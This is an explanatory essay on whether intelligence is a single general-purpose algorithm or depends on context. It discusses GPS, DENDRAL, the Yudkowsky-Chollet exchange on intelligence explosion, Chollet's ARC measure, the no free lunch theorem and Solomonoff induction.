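# Is intelligence a single general-purpose algorithm, or does it depend on context?

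## What would count as a single algorithm for intelligence

Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and the philosophy of mind all ask whether intelligence is a single general-purpose algorithm. On the single-algorithm view, one general procedure accounts for intelligence across domains, and people could find it and build it into a machine. On the contextual view, intelligence exists only relative to, or as part of, an agent's interaction with a particular environment, so there is no such procedure to find. The AI researcher François Chollet defended a version of the contextual view in a 2017 essay. The hope of finding a general procedure is about as old as AI research, and an early attempt was the General Problem Solver, a program from 1957.

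Forecasts about AI often assume either that intelligence is a single algorithm or that it depends on context. If it is a single algorithm, a laboratory might discover it suddenly, and a machine running it might get better at everything at once. But "intelligence is one algorithm" can mean at least four different things, and it is easy to answer an objection to one meaning by defending another.

### A child and a calculator

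An algorithm is a finite list of definite steps that a person or machine can carry out without further judgement. Long multiplication is one. To multiply 47 by 36, a child multiplies 47 by 6 to get 282, multiplies 47 by 30 to get 1,410, and adds the two to get 1,692. (Early AI researchers used the word more narrowly. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that an "algorithm" then meant a program with a guarantee of solving its problem, whereas AI programs ran on "heuristics", rules of thumb that might fail. In the broader sense, a program full of rules of thumb is an algorithm too.)

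An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings, called its environment, and acts on them towards some goal. The child is an agent, and her environment includes the worksheet, the pencil and the teacher who marks her answers. A skill is competence at a given task, however acquired. A pocket calculator is barely an agent, but it is more skilled at multiplication than she is.

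The interesting candidate for "the algorithm of intelligence" is a learning procedure, the rule by which a system changes with experience, rather than a specific skill such as long multiplication. A calculator has no learning procedure. An engineer built multiplication into its circuit, and doing more sums doesn't change how it works. A child starts without knowing how to multiply, but if she forgets to carry and sees her mistake marked, she can do better the next day. The procedure that lets her learn arithmetic from corrections may be the same one that later lets her learn to ride a bicycle from falls. Whether it is the same is a large part of the dispute.

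A defender of the contextual view would object that much of the child's arithmetic depends on the paper and the notation. If she had no pencil and the numbers were written as XLVII and XXXVI, she would lose much of her skill.

### Four claims in one slogan

Someone who says that intelligence is one algorithm could mean any of these:

- (a) Some program describes the agent.
- (b) One learning procedure acquires all of the agent's skills.
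- (c) That procedure is short enough for someone to discover it as an insight.
- (d) Ability is a single quantity, so that one number can rank agents.

Accepting claim (a) commits us to very little about intelligence. If the laws of physics are computable, then some program describes a person, just as some program describes a thunderstorm. Claim (a) can also be true when (b) is false. For example, a program describes the whole of a calculator with keys for multiplication, square roots and compound interest, but an engineer wrote each function separately, and no learning procedure acquired any of them.

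Claim (b) can hold while (c) fails. Suppose the child learns multiplication, swimming and French with the same mental machinery, but that machinery has hundreds of interlocking parts that evolution fitted together over millions of years. One procedure then acquires all her skills, but it is too complex to state briefly. Claim (c) also requires the procedure to be fast enough to be useful. "Try every possible answer and keep the one that checks out" is very short and very general, but for most problems it would run for billions of years.

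(c) can also hold while (d) fails. If two machines run the same short learning procedure, but one is trained only on chess games and the other only on French newspapers, the first will play chess but know no French, the second will do the reverse, and no single number will rank them. One could fairly reply that the quantity to measure is the ability to learn, which is equal in both machines. But a single scale for learning ability requires that whatever learns chess faster also learns French faster, and a short procedure doesn't guarantee that.

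Claim (d) does not imply (b) either. A faster chip speeds up every function on the calculator, so chip speed alone predicts performance on all of them, although the functions have no learning procedure in common. In psychology, the general factor (g) is the single statistical factor that summarises positive correlations between scores on different tests. It is evidence bearing on (d), but for the same reason it does not establish (b) by itself.

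### General, universal and human-level intelligence

People also disagree about how much a single procedure would have to cover. Universal intelligence, a formal measure by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is performance over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Human-level intelligence takes people as the standard. General intelligence is the ability to learn or do a wide range of tasks in the real world, and it comes in degrees.

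Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of "artificial general intelligence" by two criteria. The first is whether the system must be able to learn tasks, as a child does, or do them without learning them first, as a calculator does. The second is the range of tasks, which may be all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do.

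Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans are not general in any meaningful way. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but cheap programs beat him easily, so on their account he is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that this line of argument confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

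The answer counts against the claim that humans have universal intelligence. It counts much less against the claim that human intelligence is general to some degree, because a tiny fraction of all possible problems can still include a very wide range of actual ones. Unlike the chess program that beats him, for example, Carlsen can also learn to cook. The same paper grants that humans quickly learn a wide range of things, so part of the disagreement is about what "general" means.

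Generality is also distinct from human-level ability. A mind that could learn every trade, but only badly, would be general and well below human level. A collection of separate programs, one for each paid occupation, might match people at all of them but fail at any new occupation.

### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the first version of the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. Its method, means-ends analysis, takes a few lines to state. GPS compares the current situation with the goal, finds a difference, applies an operation that tends to remove differences of that kind, and compares again. If the operation can't be applied to the current situation, GPS first works on changing the situation so that it can, treating this as a smaller problem of the same sort.

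Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, includes a small puzzle from symbolic logic. P, Q and R stand for any three statements. The task is to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R", using only a fixed stock of rewriting rules. In outline, means-ends analysis solves it like this:

1. R stands on the left and should stand on the right. A table pairs each kind of difference with the rules that affect it, and for this one it supplies the rule that "A and B" may become "B and A". The result is "(if not P then Q) and R".
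2. The bracket has an "if... then" where the target has an "or". The table leads to a rule that turns "if A then B" into "not A, or B". The two negations on P cancel, which leaves "(P or Q) and R".
3. P and Q are in the wrong order. A swap gives "(Q or P) and R", which matches the target, and the program stops.

The same core program also worked on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which a small boat must carry both groups across a river without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The core dealt only with "objects", "operators" and the differences between objects, and it took up about 4,700 words of machine memory. Everything specific to a subject, such as facts about logic or boats, was in a separate part that Newell called a task environment, which took up roughly 2,100 words for logic and 900 for the puzzle.

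By those figures the general part was the larger one, but this is weaker evidence for generality than it seems, because a programmer wrote the task environments. For each new subject, someone had to supply the operators, the tests for whether two objects match, an order of importance among the differences, and the table that pairs differences with operators. The guide lists some twenty items of this kind. In the logic puzzle, the table provides much of what is needed to find the solution, because it shows which rule removes which difference. GPS-2-2 was a general way of *using* knowledge that somebody else had organized. It is not an example of (b), because it had no learning procedure that produced the tables.

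Within a decade other researchers were arguing that knowledge mattered more than the general method. In *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971), Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg drew on their experience with DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, the record of the fragments that an electron beam knocks out of it. DENDRAL at first used the same scheme for every molecule, in which a generator listed the chemically plausible structures and a predictor calculated the spectrum each would give. On larger molecules the generator produced too many candidates, and the predictor took too much computation to run on them all.

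So the team wrote special rules for each chemical family. They estimated that the rules for amines, a family of nitrogen compounds, ran up to 30,000 times faster than the program's most general methods. One amine in their results has 14,715,813 possible structures. The rules cut these to 1,284,792 using the mass spectrum alone, and to one when a second instrument supplied the number of methyl groups. Much of that last reduction came from better data, so it can't be credited entirely to specialised reasoning. Feigenbaum later noted that the generalisation "knowledge is power" first appeared in print in this paper.

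DENDRAL's designers ended up with a variant of what they called the "big switch" theory of generality. A switch at the front of the program sends each problem to the specialized methods for its chemical family, or to the general methods if there are none. This is a larger version of the many-keyed calculator. One program describes all of DENDRAL, so (a) holds, but chemists and programmers added the skills one family at a time, so (b) fails.

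In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Goldstein and Papert (1977) announced a "shift in paradigm", from the search for a few powerful techniques to the question of how to represent large amounts of knowledge. Looking back in 1983, Newell doubted that the change was a paradigm shift and thought the field had broadened instead. He observed that search of the GPS kind kept appearing in the new knowledge-heavy programs, except where the problems were very easy relative to the knowledge that people had put in. DENDRAL's work on amines fits this exception, because the special rules left almost nothing for the general search to do.

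The episode is good evidence that a general *solving* method is weak without particular knowledge, but it does not refute the single-algorithm view, because it leaves open how a system might acquire that knowledge. Feigenbaum and colleagues on the DENDRAL team saw this, and suggested that the significant problem might be learning how to acquire the rules, rather than tuning one more specialist program by hand. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, describe the project's strategy in retrospect as an attempt to reach generality by automating the acquisition of task-specific knowledge, which is a search for a general learner, something like (b).

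### Yudkowsky's warning against a simple principle

Some critics of claim (c) firmly believed in general intelligence. The clearest example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he wrote that intelligence "is the complex expression of a complex set of principles", rather than of a simple set. He blamed AI's earlier failures on the search for a "single essence of intelligence", which he attributed to "physics envy", the expectation that one discovery will explain everything, as a few equations do in physics. He pointed out that knowing a bicycle consists of atoms is not enough to build one.

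Yudkowsky gives two main grounds. The first is the record of AI projects that were each based on a single idea and were oversold. The second is evolution. He quotes the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who say that evolution has no special tendency to build organisms on simple and general principles. Neither ground settles the matter. The record he cites ends in 2002, and the second point is about how human minds came about, while Yudkowsky accepts that engineers can depart from evolution's methods. He also admits to a bias against the search for a single essence.

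His replacement helps with a difficulty in (b). Anyone can bundle fifty programs together and call them one procedure, so (b) needs a test for what counts as a single procedure. Yudkowsky describes the mind as a "supersystem" whose parts specialise in internal functions as well as in particular outside skills. He compares it to the body, where the heart supplies oxygen to every part rather than serving one activity such as chasing prey. Without the heart, the whole body stops working. DENDRAL's specialists divide the work by subject matter, so removing the rules for ethers would leave the rules for amines working as well as before. If a mind's parts mostly divide the work by function, as memory and vision do, and every skill draws on them, then it is reasonable to call them one learning procedure, however many parts there are, which satisfies (b) without (c).

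Yudkowsky also warned that "genericity is not the same as generality". Neural networks are programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. He considered them generic because, with enough computing power, people could train them on any problem where small improvements lead towards a solution. He did not think this made them generally intelligent, or even complete systems.

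Yudkowsky did not suppose that intelligence rests on one simple principle, but he still thought that machines could overtake people. Later in the same paper, he counts recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design, among the main advantages that artificial minds might have over evolved ones. Fifteen years later, in 2017, Chollet argued against the intelligence explosion, a hypothesised runaway process based on the same idea, in which AI systems improve AI systems.

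## The argument that intelligence depends on context

Chollet, a Google engineer known for the deep learning library Keras, called his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He thought that forecasts of such an explosion went wrong at the start, by treating intelligence as a "brain in jar" that someone could improve without changing anything around it. Yudkowsky answered him almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute.)

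The essay also covers IQ, economics and the pace of science, but its view of intelligence comes down to four steps:

1. No problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. This is the no free lunch theorem.
2. Every intelligence we know of is specialised. Go programs are specialised in Go, octopuses in being octopuses, and humans in being human.
3. An agent, its body, its surroundings and its culture produce intelligent behaviour together.
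4. So there is no general procedure, independent of context, for anyone to find and install in a machine.

To support step 3, Chollet pointed out that a gifted person 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He also cited reports of children who grew up outside human society and never acquired language. He concluded that adjusting an agent's brain alone could not raise its intelligence without limit, just as speeding up the conveyor belt could not raise a factory's output.

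### Where the inference is weakest

The conclusion does not need step 1. Step 1 would also not be enough to establish the conclusion, for the same reason that Goldfeder and colleagues' point about all possible problems did not rule out general intelligence.

Step 2 is more relevant, but it depends on how broad a speciality can be, since "being human" includes carpentry, chess and linear algebra. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives better evidence. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of points. When there are few points on a flat map, people can find nearly the best route by eye. When experimenters asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a very simple rule based on picking the farthest point. The two tasks are formally almost the same, so the result suggests that people were using a visual ability, perhaps one that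 evolved for navigation, rather than a general method for finding routes. But a person who learns the simple rule can then apply it, so the result is better evidence about unaided perception than about what people can learn.

The argument is weakest in the move from step 3 to step 4. Yeast makes bread rise only in combination with flour, water and warmth, yet bakers use the same yeast in many kinds of dough. To reach his conclusion, Chollet needs the further premise that whatever the agent contributes is useless, or nearly so, outside the context it came from. He tries to support something like this premise with his best-known example.

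### A human brain in an octopus's body

Chollet asks whether a newly created human brain, placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, would learn to use eight limbs or survive more than a few days. He thinks the brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head, and that it needs these expectations to start controlling a body.

Yudkowsky replied that a built-in expectation may or may not be one that experience can correct. He illustrated the difference with coin flips. Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for estimating the chance of heads from the flips so far. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). Someone who has seen 72 heads and 26 tails therefore expects heads with probability 73/100. A second predictor always answers 73%, whatever it sees. The two start out with the same answer,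 but suppose both now get a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time. The stubborn predictor never improves. The estimate from Laplace's rule falls to about 13% after a thousand flips and below 8% after ten thousand. (Yudkowsky suggests that a thousand would be enough, which is a little optimistic.)

The part of the brain that controls movement might resemble either predictor. Yudkowsky called this an empirical question, and nobody has done the experiment. Survival over a few days would be a poor test of whether a brain can learn, because a slow learner could die before it learned to feed itself. A human newborn, left alone in its own body, wouldn't survive long either.

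Yudkowsky also proposed letting people steer an octopus-like robot from a console. He expected them to do better than the raw motor system would, because people learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which our ancestors never did. This is plausible, but it changes the example. The people at the console grew up in human bodies, and an engineer has turned eight limbs into controls that suit two hands. A defender of the contextual view could say that their success would be partly due to the console's design.

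His last point seems to me the strongest. Even if a human brain could never manage an octopus's body, that would only show a limit of human brains. Animals that evolved with a different random body in each generation would presumably have brains that could adapt to many bodies, and engineers could train a program on randomly generated bodies. Such a program would still need some experience of each new body, but three days might be enough, and Chollet's argument gives no reason to expect it to take thirty years.

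Yudkowsky answered the "brain in jar" charge by saying he knew of no major technical figure in the field, including himself and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who claimed that problem-solving could happen independently of an environment. He claimed that some systems work in a much wider range of environments than others. Humans, for example, can function on the Moon, while octopuses can't. One could object that astronauts needed spacesuits, a rocket and thousands of colleagues to reach the Moon, which is the kind of outside help Chollet had in mind. Yudkowsky answers this sort of objection by noting that chimpanzees also have bodies, surroundings and companions, yet humans are much smarter. Both species depend on context, so that dependence alone cannot show that large differences between agents are impossible. Chollet could reply that the human advantage lies mostly in culture, but the disagreement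 would then be over the factual question of where the advantage comes from, rather than over what intelligence is.

Culture may also be replaceable. Human Go players learn from centuries of recorded games and from stronger opponents. AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017, had neither, but Yudkowsky noted that it far surpassed human play after three days of games against itself. Go suits this kind of practice because its rules are exact and a computer can play it very fast, which isn't true of a skill like carpentry. Still, AlphaGo Zero shows that some learners can do without a context that humans need.

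### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that intelligence depends on context may mean any of three things:

- *Weak form:* an agent's performance varies with its environment.
- *Middle form:* we can define an agent's ability only relative to a class of environments.
- *Strong form:* intelligence is not a property of the agent at all.

Everyone accepts the weak form, which is consistent with claims (a) to (d). Even (d), that one number can rank agents, could still hold, because a noisy classroom might lower every pupil's marks without changing their order. The factory comparison supports only the weak form, because the conveyor belt has its own speed even though output depends on the whole line.

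If the middle form is true, (d) is false unless someone first specifies which environments count. A single ranking may still be possible within those environments. The middle form is compatible with (a), (b) and (c), because one short learning procedure could acquire all of an agent's skills even if those skills covered only some environments.

The desert ant is a good example of the middle form. It finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of the distances and directions it has travelled. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes how the two sides interpret this case. One side says that ants and people have different approximate solutions to the same problem, which is planning a path under uncertainty. The other says that ants and people are solving different problems, which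 seem the same only from a human observer's point of view. This second interpretation makes it harder to use the ant as an example of a method that is excellent in the desert and terrible in a forest, because that comparison makes sense only if getting home is the same problem in both places.

Kelly (2017) presented a popular version of the middle form in *The AI Cargo Cult*, published earlier that year than Chollet's essay. He argued that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. Squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but are unimpressive in other ways. He also argued from engineering that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist.

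Kelly's examples count against (d), but they don't rule out general intelligence as a matter of degree. He allows that people could build a "Swiss-army knife" mind that does many things fairly well. He also claims that human minds are not general-purpose, but this doesn't follow from the absence of a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also rejects the single scale but keeps the idea of a general ability. On its account, an AI system might have outstanding general intelligence and still fail at tasks that look easy to us.

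### Intelligence as a property of the whole situation

*Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) offers one of the more careful arguments for the strong form, that intelligence does not belong to the agent alone. It defines intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks. A disposition is a tendency that shows itself under the right conditions, as a fragile glass breaks when someone strikes it. Barack and Jaegle give the example of a circuit made of a battery, a wire and a bulb socket, which is disposed to light any bulb screwed into it. If you remove any part, the bulb stays dark, so the disposition belongs to the circuit as a whole. They think agents are similar. Because an agent does much worse at its tasks outside the contexts that suit it, they conclude that intelligence belongs to "agents-in-contexts".

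If they are right, (b) and (c) fail as claims about intelligence, because no learning procedure inside the agent could account for intelligence on its own. (d) fails too, because the agent is no longer the thing to rank, and Barack and Jaegle add that intelligence cannot be compared between agents. Only (a) can still hold, since some program may describe the agent, but the agent would be only part of what is intelligent.

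Barack and Jaegle's own examples make me doubt that the strong form settles much. The battery can't light a bulb alone, but they accept that it has a disposition of its own, to produce current. You can take it out of the circuit and put it in a radio. Someone who believes in (b) could say that the learning procedure is like the battery, and that a single procedure drives all of an agent's skills. Whether that is true doesn't depend on whether we apply the word "intelligence" to the battery or to the circuit. Barack and Jaegle also mention a fragile glass packed in soft material, which doesn't break when struck but is still fragile. An agent that fails in strange surroundings could likewise have an ability that those surroundings prevent it from showing.

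Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, reaches a similar position by another route. On his account of "situative intelligence", to call a system intelligent is to judge how it handles particular situations. It does not attribute to the system a capacity that it has regardless of context. He calls this judgement a "thick evaluation". Philosophers call a concept thick when it describes and evaluates at once. *Making Intelligence* (2022) gives "open-minded" and "health" as examples, and argues that "intelligent" is another, since it is a term of praise that also claims to report facts about someone's abilities. (A related account, by Attard-Frost, treats intelligence as "value-laden cognitive performance", and *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) prefers it to measures that rely on standardised tasks for isolated individuals.)

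Klotz uses the idea to ask what general intelligence is worth over evolutionary time. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000, so if survival is the standard, the crabs are far ahead. The comparison illustrates how much a verdict depends on the standard, but it doesn't show that there is nothing inside the agent to find. "Healthy" is also an evaluative word, but a healthy heart is still a physical thing that surgeons can transplant. Klotz also accepts that general intelligence gives humans extraordinary power, and he describes it as flexibility across domains that helps its owner acquire other abilities. This flexibility is very close to the capacity his definition was meant to replace. One could reconcile it with his definition by saying that people have the flexibility and that calling it "intelligent" is the judgement, but that would leave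 (b) unaffected.

In a biological variant of the argument, intelligence belongs to the agent but depends on the agent's needs. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, holds that an organism's surroundings matter to it because it needs them to stay alive, and that a machine without such needs has only its makers' intelligence. He thinks universal intelligence would require a universal environment, one without any particular features. He also warns against inferring an inner capacity from clever behaviour and then using that capacity to explain the behaviour. Molière's doctor makes this mistake when he says that a sleeping potion works because of its "dormitive principle". The warning applies to anyone who holds (b) but cannot state the procedure.

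Bruiger's positive definition is less convincing. He says that intelligence, biologically, is the ability to survive, so every living thing has it. He admits that this sounds trivial. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that definitions of this kind make the word apply to every surviving species, so it no longer distinguishes anything. Bruiger also allows that full artificial intelligence may be possible, because he thinks some form of selection might produce a machine with needs of its own. His view would make general intelligence hard to build, but it doesn't establish that there is no such thing.

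### Chollet's 2019 measure

Two years after the essay, Chollet proposed a way of measuring intelligence. He wanted to separate it from skill, because developers can "buy" skill at a task by programming in the answers or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. In his definition, the intelligence of a system is the efficiency with which it acquires skills over a scope of tasks, taking account of its priors (what it has built in), its experience, and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. The scope is the range of tasks that count. In simplified form, the formula is:

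*intelligence over a scope = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]*

Value is how much we care about the task. For the other quantities, Chollet starts from the shortest program that does the task well enough, and expresses each as a share of the information in that program:

- Priors are the share that the system already has before training.
- Experience is the relevant information that is new to the system during training, added up step by step.
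- Generalisation difficulty is the share that is still missing if you have both the system's starting state and the simplest program that gets all the training examples right.

Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task. Both start with priors of 0.2, and the task's generalisation difficulty is 0.4 for each. The fast learner needs experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2) = 1. The slow learner needs 0.6, so it scores 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5. By this measure, the fast learner is twice as intelligent. A pocket calculator scores zero at multiplication because its circuits already contain the whole solution, which leaves nothing to generalise.

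In the full formula, the score is also an average over the different courses of training a system might receive, and courses that don't bring the system to the required skill add nothing to it. Better teaching can therefore raise the score. Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for realistic tasks, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Chollet meant it as a guide for designing tests, and he used it to design the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles that assume only basic knowledge such as counting and the persistence of objects. He also said that his definition of intelligence was not the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in the form of a dialogue, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it.

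### Whether the measure keeps the 2017 claim

Chollet's 2019 measure gives a system an intelligence score only after someone chooses which tasks to include and how much to value each one. Suppose system A scores 1.0 on grid puzzles and 0.2 on learning French, and system B scores 0.5 on both. If the two tasks count equally, A has the higher average, 0.6 to 0.5. If the French scores are tripled before averaging, B has the higher average, 1.0 to 0.8. Chollet therefore rejects universal intelligence as a goal and calls AI "a deeply contextual and open-ended endeavour". He recommends limiting the scope to human tasks because they are the only ones we can currently assess.

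But with this measure, Chollet gives up the strong form of the argument. Once the scope is fixed, the score belongs to a particular system, with its own starting state and way of learning. He says that the built-in strategies by which people turn experience into knowledge *are* intelligence, and that understanding them is in effect the goal of the field. Intelligence would then be something researchers could find and perhaps install, which step 4 of the 2017 argument denied. He also says that people may build systems that generalise better than humans or over a broader scope, and that these systems would be more intelligent than humans. In the essay, he placed most human intelligence outside the brain, in tools and civilisation. In a footnote to the 2019 paper, he grants that pooling people or giving them external resources makes them more general, but calls the increase "incremental".

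This is probably why Oldenburg and colleagues list ARC among the examples of the opposing view, that intelligence is a single universal capacity. This seems to me only half right. ARC does compare people and machines on one scale, but Chollet says the scale applies to a human range of tasks. His measure is compatible with (b) and neutral on (c), and under it (d) holds only within a scope.

He kept his objection to the intelligence explosion. In an interview from AI Podcast Clips, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he says that recursive self-improvement is real, but that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck, because "no system exists in isolation". This argument requires only the weak form and some facts about bottlenecks, so it would work just as well if intelligence were a single algorithm.

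His more recent public arguments are mostly about methods. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* summarises an August 2024 keynote in which he argued that large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, could not reach artificial general intelligence just by getting bigger. A 2025 copy of the post says that he favours combining deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that solves the task. AI models have improved a great deal on the ARC tests since that talk, so his forecast about language models needs checking against newer evidence. But his recommendation suggests that he no longer holds the strong form, since someone who did would have little reason to recommend one method over another for building general intelligence into a machine.

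## Whether one procedure can do well on every problem

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that any two search methods have the same average performance over all possible problems. Chollet began his 2017 argument with this theorem, and Goldfeder and colleagues rely on it in their 2026 paper. The proof is sound, and the dispute is over whether this average is relevant to the problems that people, animals and machines actually meet.

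### Guessing the third bit

A small case shows why the theorem is true. There are eight strings of three bits: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. Suppose someone shows you the first two bits of a string and asks for the third. You may use any rule that gives a definite answer for each of the four possible openings (00, 01, 10 and 11).

Each opening belongs to exactly two of the eight strings, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1. Whatever your rule predicts, it is right about one of the two and wrong about the other. There are four openings, so every rule is right on exactly four of the eight strings.

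The rule "repeat the first bit" is right on 000, 010, 101 and 111, the strings most people would say have a pattern, because their bits either stay the same or alternate. It is wrong on 001, 011, 100 and 110. In a world that produced only the first four strings, the rule would always be right and the opposite rule always wrong. The theorem would still be true in that world, but half of the strings it averages over would never occur.

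Wolpert and Macready proved the result for search. In their setting, a problem *f* gives a cost to every point in some finite set, and an algorithm *a* examines the points one at a time, using the costs it has already seen to choose the next point. Let *d* be the list of costs it has found after examining *m* different points. For any two algorithms,

*sum over all f of P(d | f, m, a₁) = sum over all f of P(d | f, m, a₂)*

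The reason is the same as with the strings. If every assignment of costs to points counts equally, the costs seen so far carry no information about the rest, so no choice of the next point is better than another. Averaged over all landscapes, a method that climbs is no better at finding the highest point than one that descends or one that picks points at random. But in most of those landscapes, the height of one spot has nothing to do with the height of the spot beside it. Climbing works on real hills because the ground near a high point is usually high too.

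Wolpert and Macready expected the objection that real problems have structure, and they accepted that nobody faces a uniform mix of problems. They replied that structure alone doesn't justify any particular algorithm, because one also has to know what the structure is and choose the algorithm to match. If you knew that only four of the eight strings ever occur, but not which four, you would have no reason to repeat the first bit rather than reverse it. Later, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, they again concluded that doing better than random takes knowledge of the particular problem.

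Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, give a sharper version that specifies when the tie occurs. All algorithms perform equally on average over a set of problems, by every measure of performance, if and only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling the values assigned to a problem's points, in any way, always gives a problem in the set. A collection of maps of real mountain ranges fails this condition, because shuffling the heights on a map of the Alps doesn't give a map of a real mountain range.

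### From the theorem to general intelligence

Chollet concluded from the theorem that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that a problem-solving algorithm "can only be understood with respect to a specific problem". Goldfeder and colleagues use it to argue against defining artificial general intelligence as the ability to do anything computable. They call that goal infeasible, and add that a learner can improve only by making assumptions about the problems it will face.

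Their last point is correct, and the three-bit strings illustrate it. Researchers call assumptions of this kind an inductive bias, which makes a learner favour some patterns over others before it has seen any data. An inductive bias can be narrow, such as "the bits stay the same or alternate", or broad, such as "some short program generates the bits", which covers a vast range of patterns. So the theorem rules out a learner with no inductive bias, but it doesn't rule out one learner for many domains.

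Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from finite energy. If one system uses its energy on a finite set of tasks and another spreads the same energy over infinitely many, the first will do better on its tasks because the second has almost no energy for each. They present this as a restatement of the no free lunch theorem, but it is a separate argument. Wolpert and Macready count only how many points an algorithm examines, not its computing time, so their result would hold even for a machine with unlimited computing power. The energy argument, by contrast, would apply even in a world full of patterns.

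The argument that a general system must spread its energy thinly across tasks depends on two doubtful assumptions. One is that the system divides its energy in advance. A person who can learn any of a thousand trades doesn't spend a thousandth of her effort on each. She waits to see which one she needs. The other assumption is that work on one task is useless for the rest, but someone who learns algebra for physics can also use it in economics.

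Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning one task can help with another, and they make two better arguments about resources. When tasks have little in common, training one network on all of them can make it worse at each (negative transfer). Planning problems can also take impossibly long to solve in the worst case, so an agent that must handle arbitrary environments can't expect to do so with little computation. These arguments make it unlikely that one system of limited size could be the best at everything. They don't show that it would be bad at most things, or that one learning procedure couldn't produce all its skills.

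### The price of expecting patterns

Yudkowsky's reply, on MIRI's website, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and thought that citing it to show the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky then explains the mathematics with Laplace's rule of succession, the formula from his octopus example. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). That is 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads in a row, and 151/227, or about 67%, after 150 heads and 75 tails.

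A predictor that assumes nothing about patterns, and so treats every sequence of coin flips as equally likely, can't learn anything from past flips. After a thousand heads, it still gives the next flip a 50% chance of being heads, because it assigns the same probability to a thousand heads followed by a tail as to a thousand heads followed by another. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1,001/1,002.

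Laplace's rule does lose some accuracy when there is no pattern to find, but the loss is small. Suppose a fair coin is flipped 100 times and gives 50 heads. A predictor that always answers 50% gives that exact sequence a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The probabilities Laplace's rule gives for each flip, multiplied together, come to about an eighth of that. But if all 100 flips are heads, Laplace's rule gives the sequence a probability of 1/101, which is about 10²⁸ times as much as the other predictor gives it.

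Yudkowsky uses such comparisons to put predictors in order, from less general to more general:

| Predictor | What it can learn | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 73% heads | Nothing, but it suits one coin perfectly | Every other coin |
| Laplace's rule | The bias of any coin | Patterns in the order of flips, such as heads, tails, tails, repeated |
| Solomonoff induction | Any pattern that a program can generate | Sequences with no pattern shorter than themselves |

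He places people between Laplace's rule and Solomonoff induction. Over all possible sequences, these predictors would guess right equally often, so the ranking holds only for the kinds of sequences our world tends to produce. Finding the simple process behind a sequence meets Chollet's demand for a specific problem, though it is a very broad one.

Past regularity can't prove that the world will stay regular, because the argument would have to assume that the future will resemble the past. David Hume raised this difficulty, known as the problem of induction, in the 1700s. It is no worse for a general learner than for a specialist, since an octopus and a Go program also depend on the future resembling the past. The problem therefore gives the contextual view no advantage.

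### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff found a way to state the assumption of regularity without naming any particular pattern. Take a computer that can run any program, and feed it the results of coin flips as if they were a program. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of *L* bits is 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves it. The prior probability of a sequence is then the chance that the computer's output begins with that sequence:

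*M(x) = sum of 2⁻ᴸ over all programs whose output begins with x*

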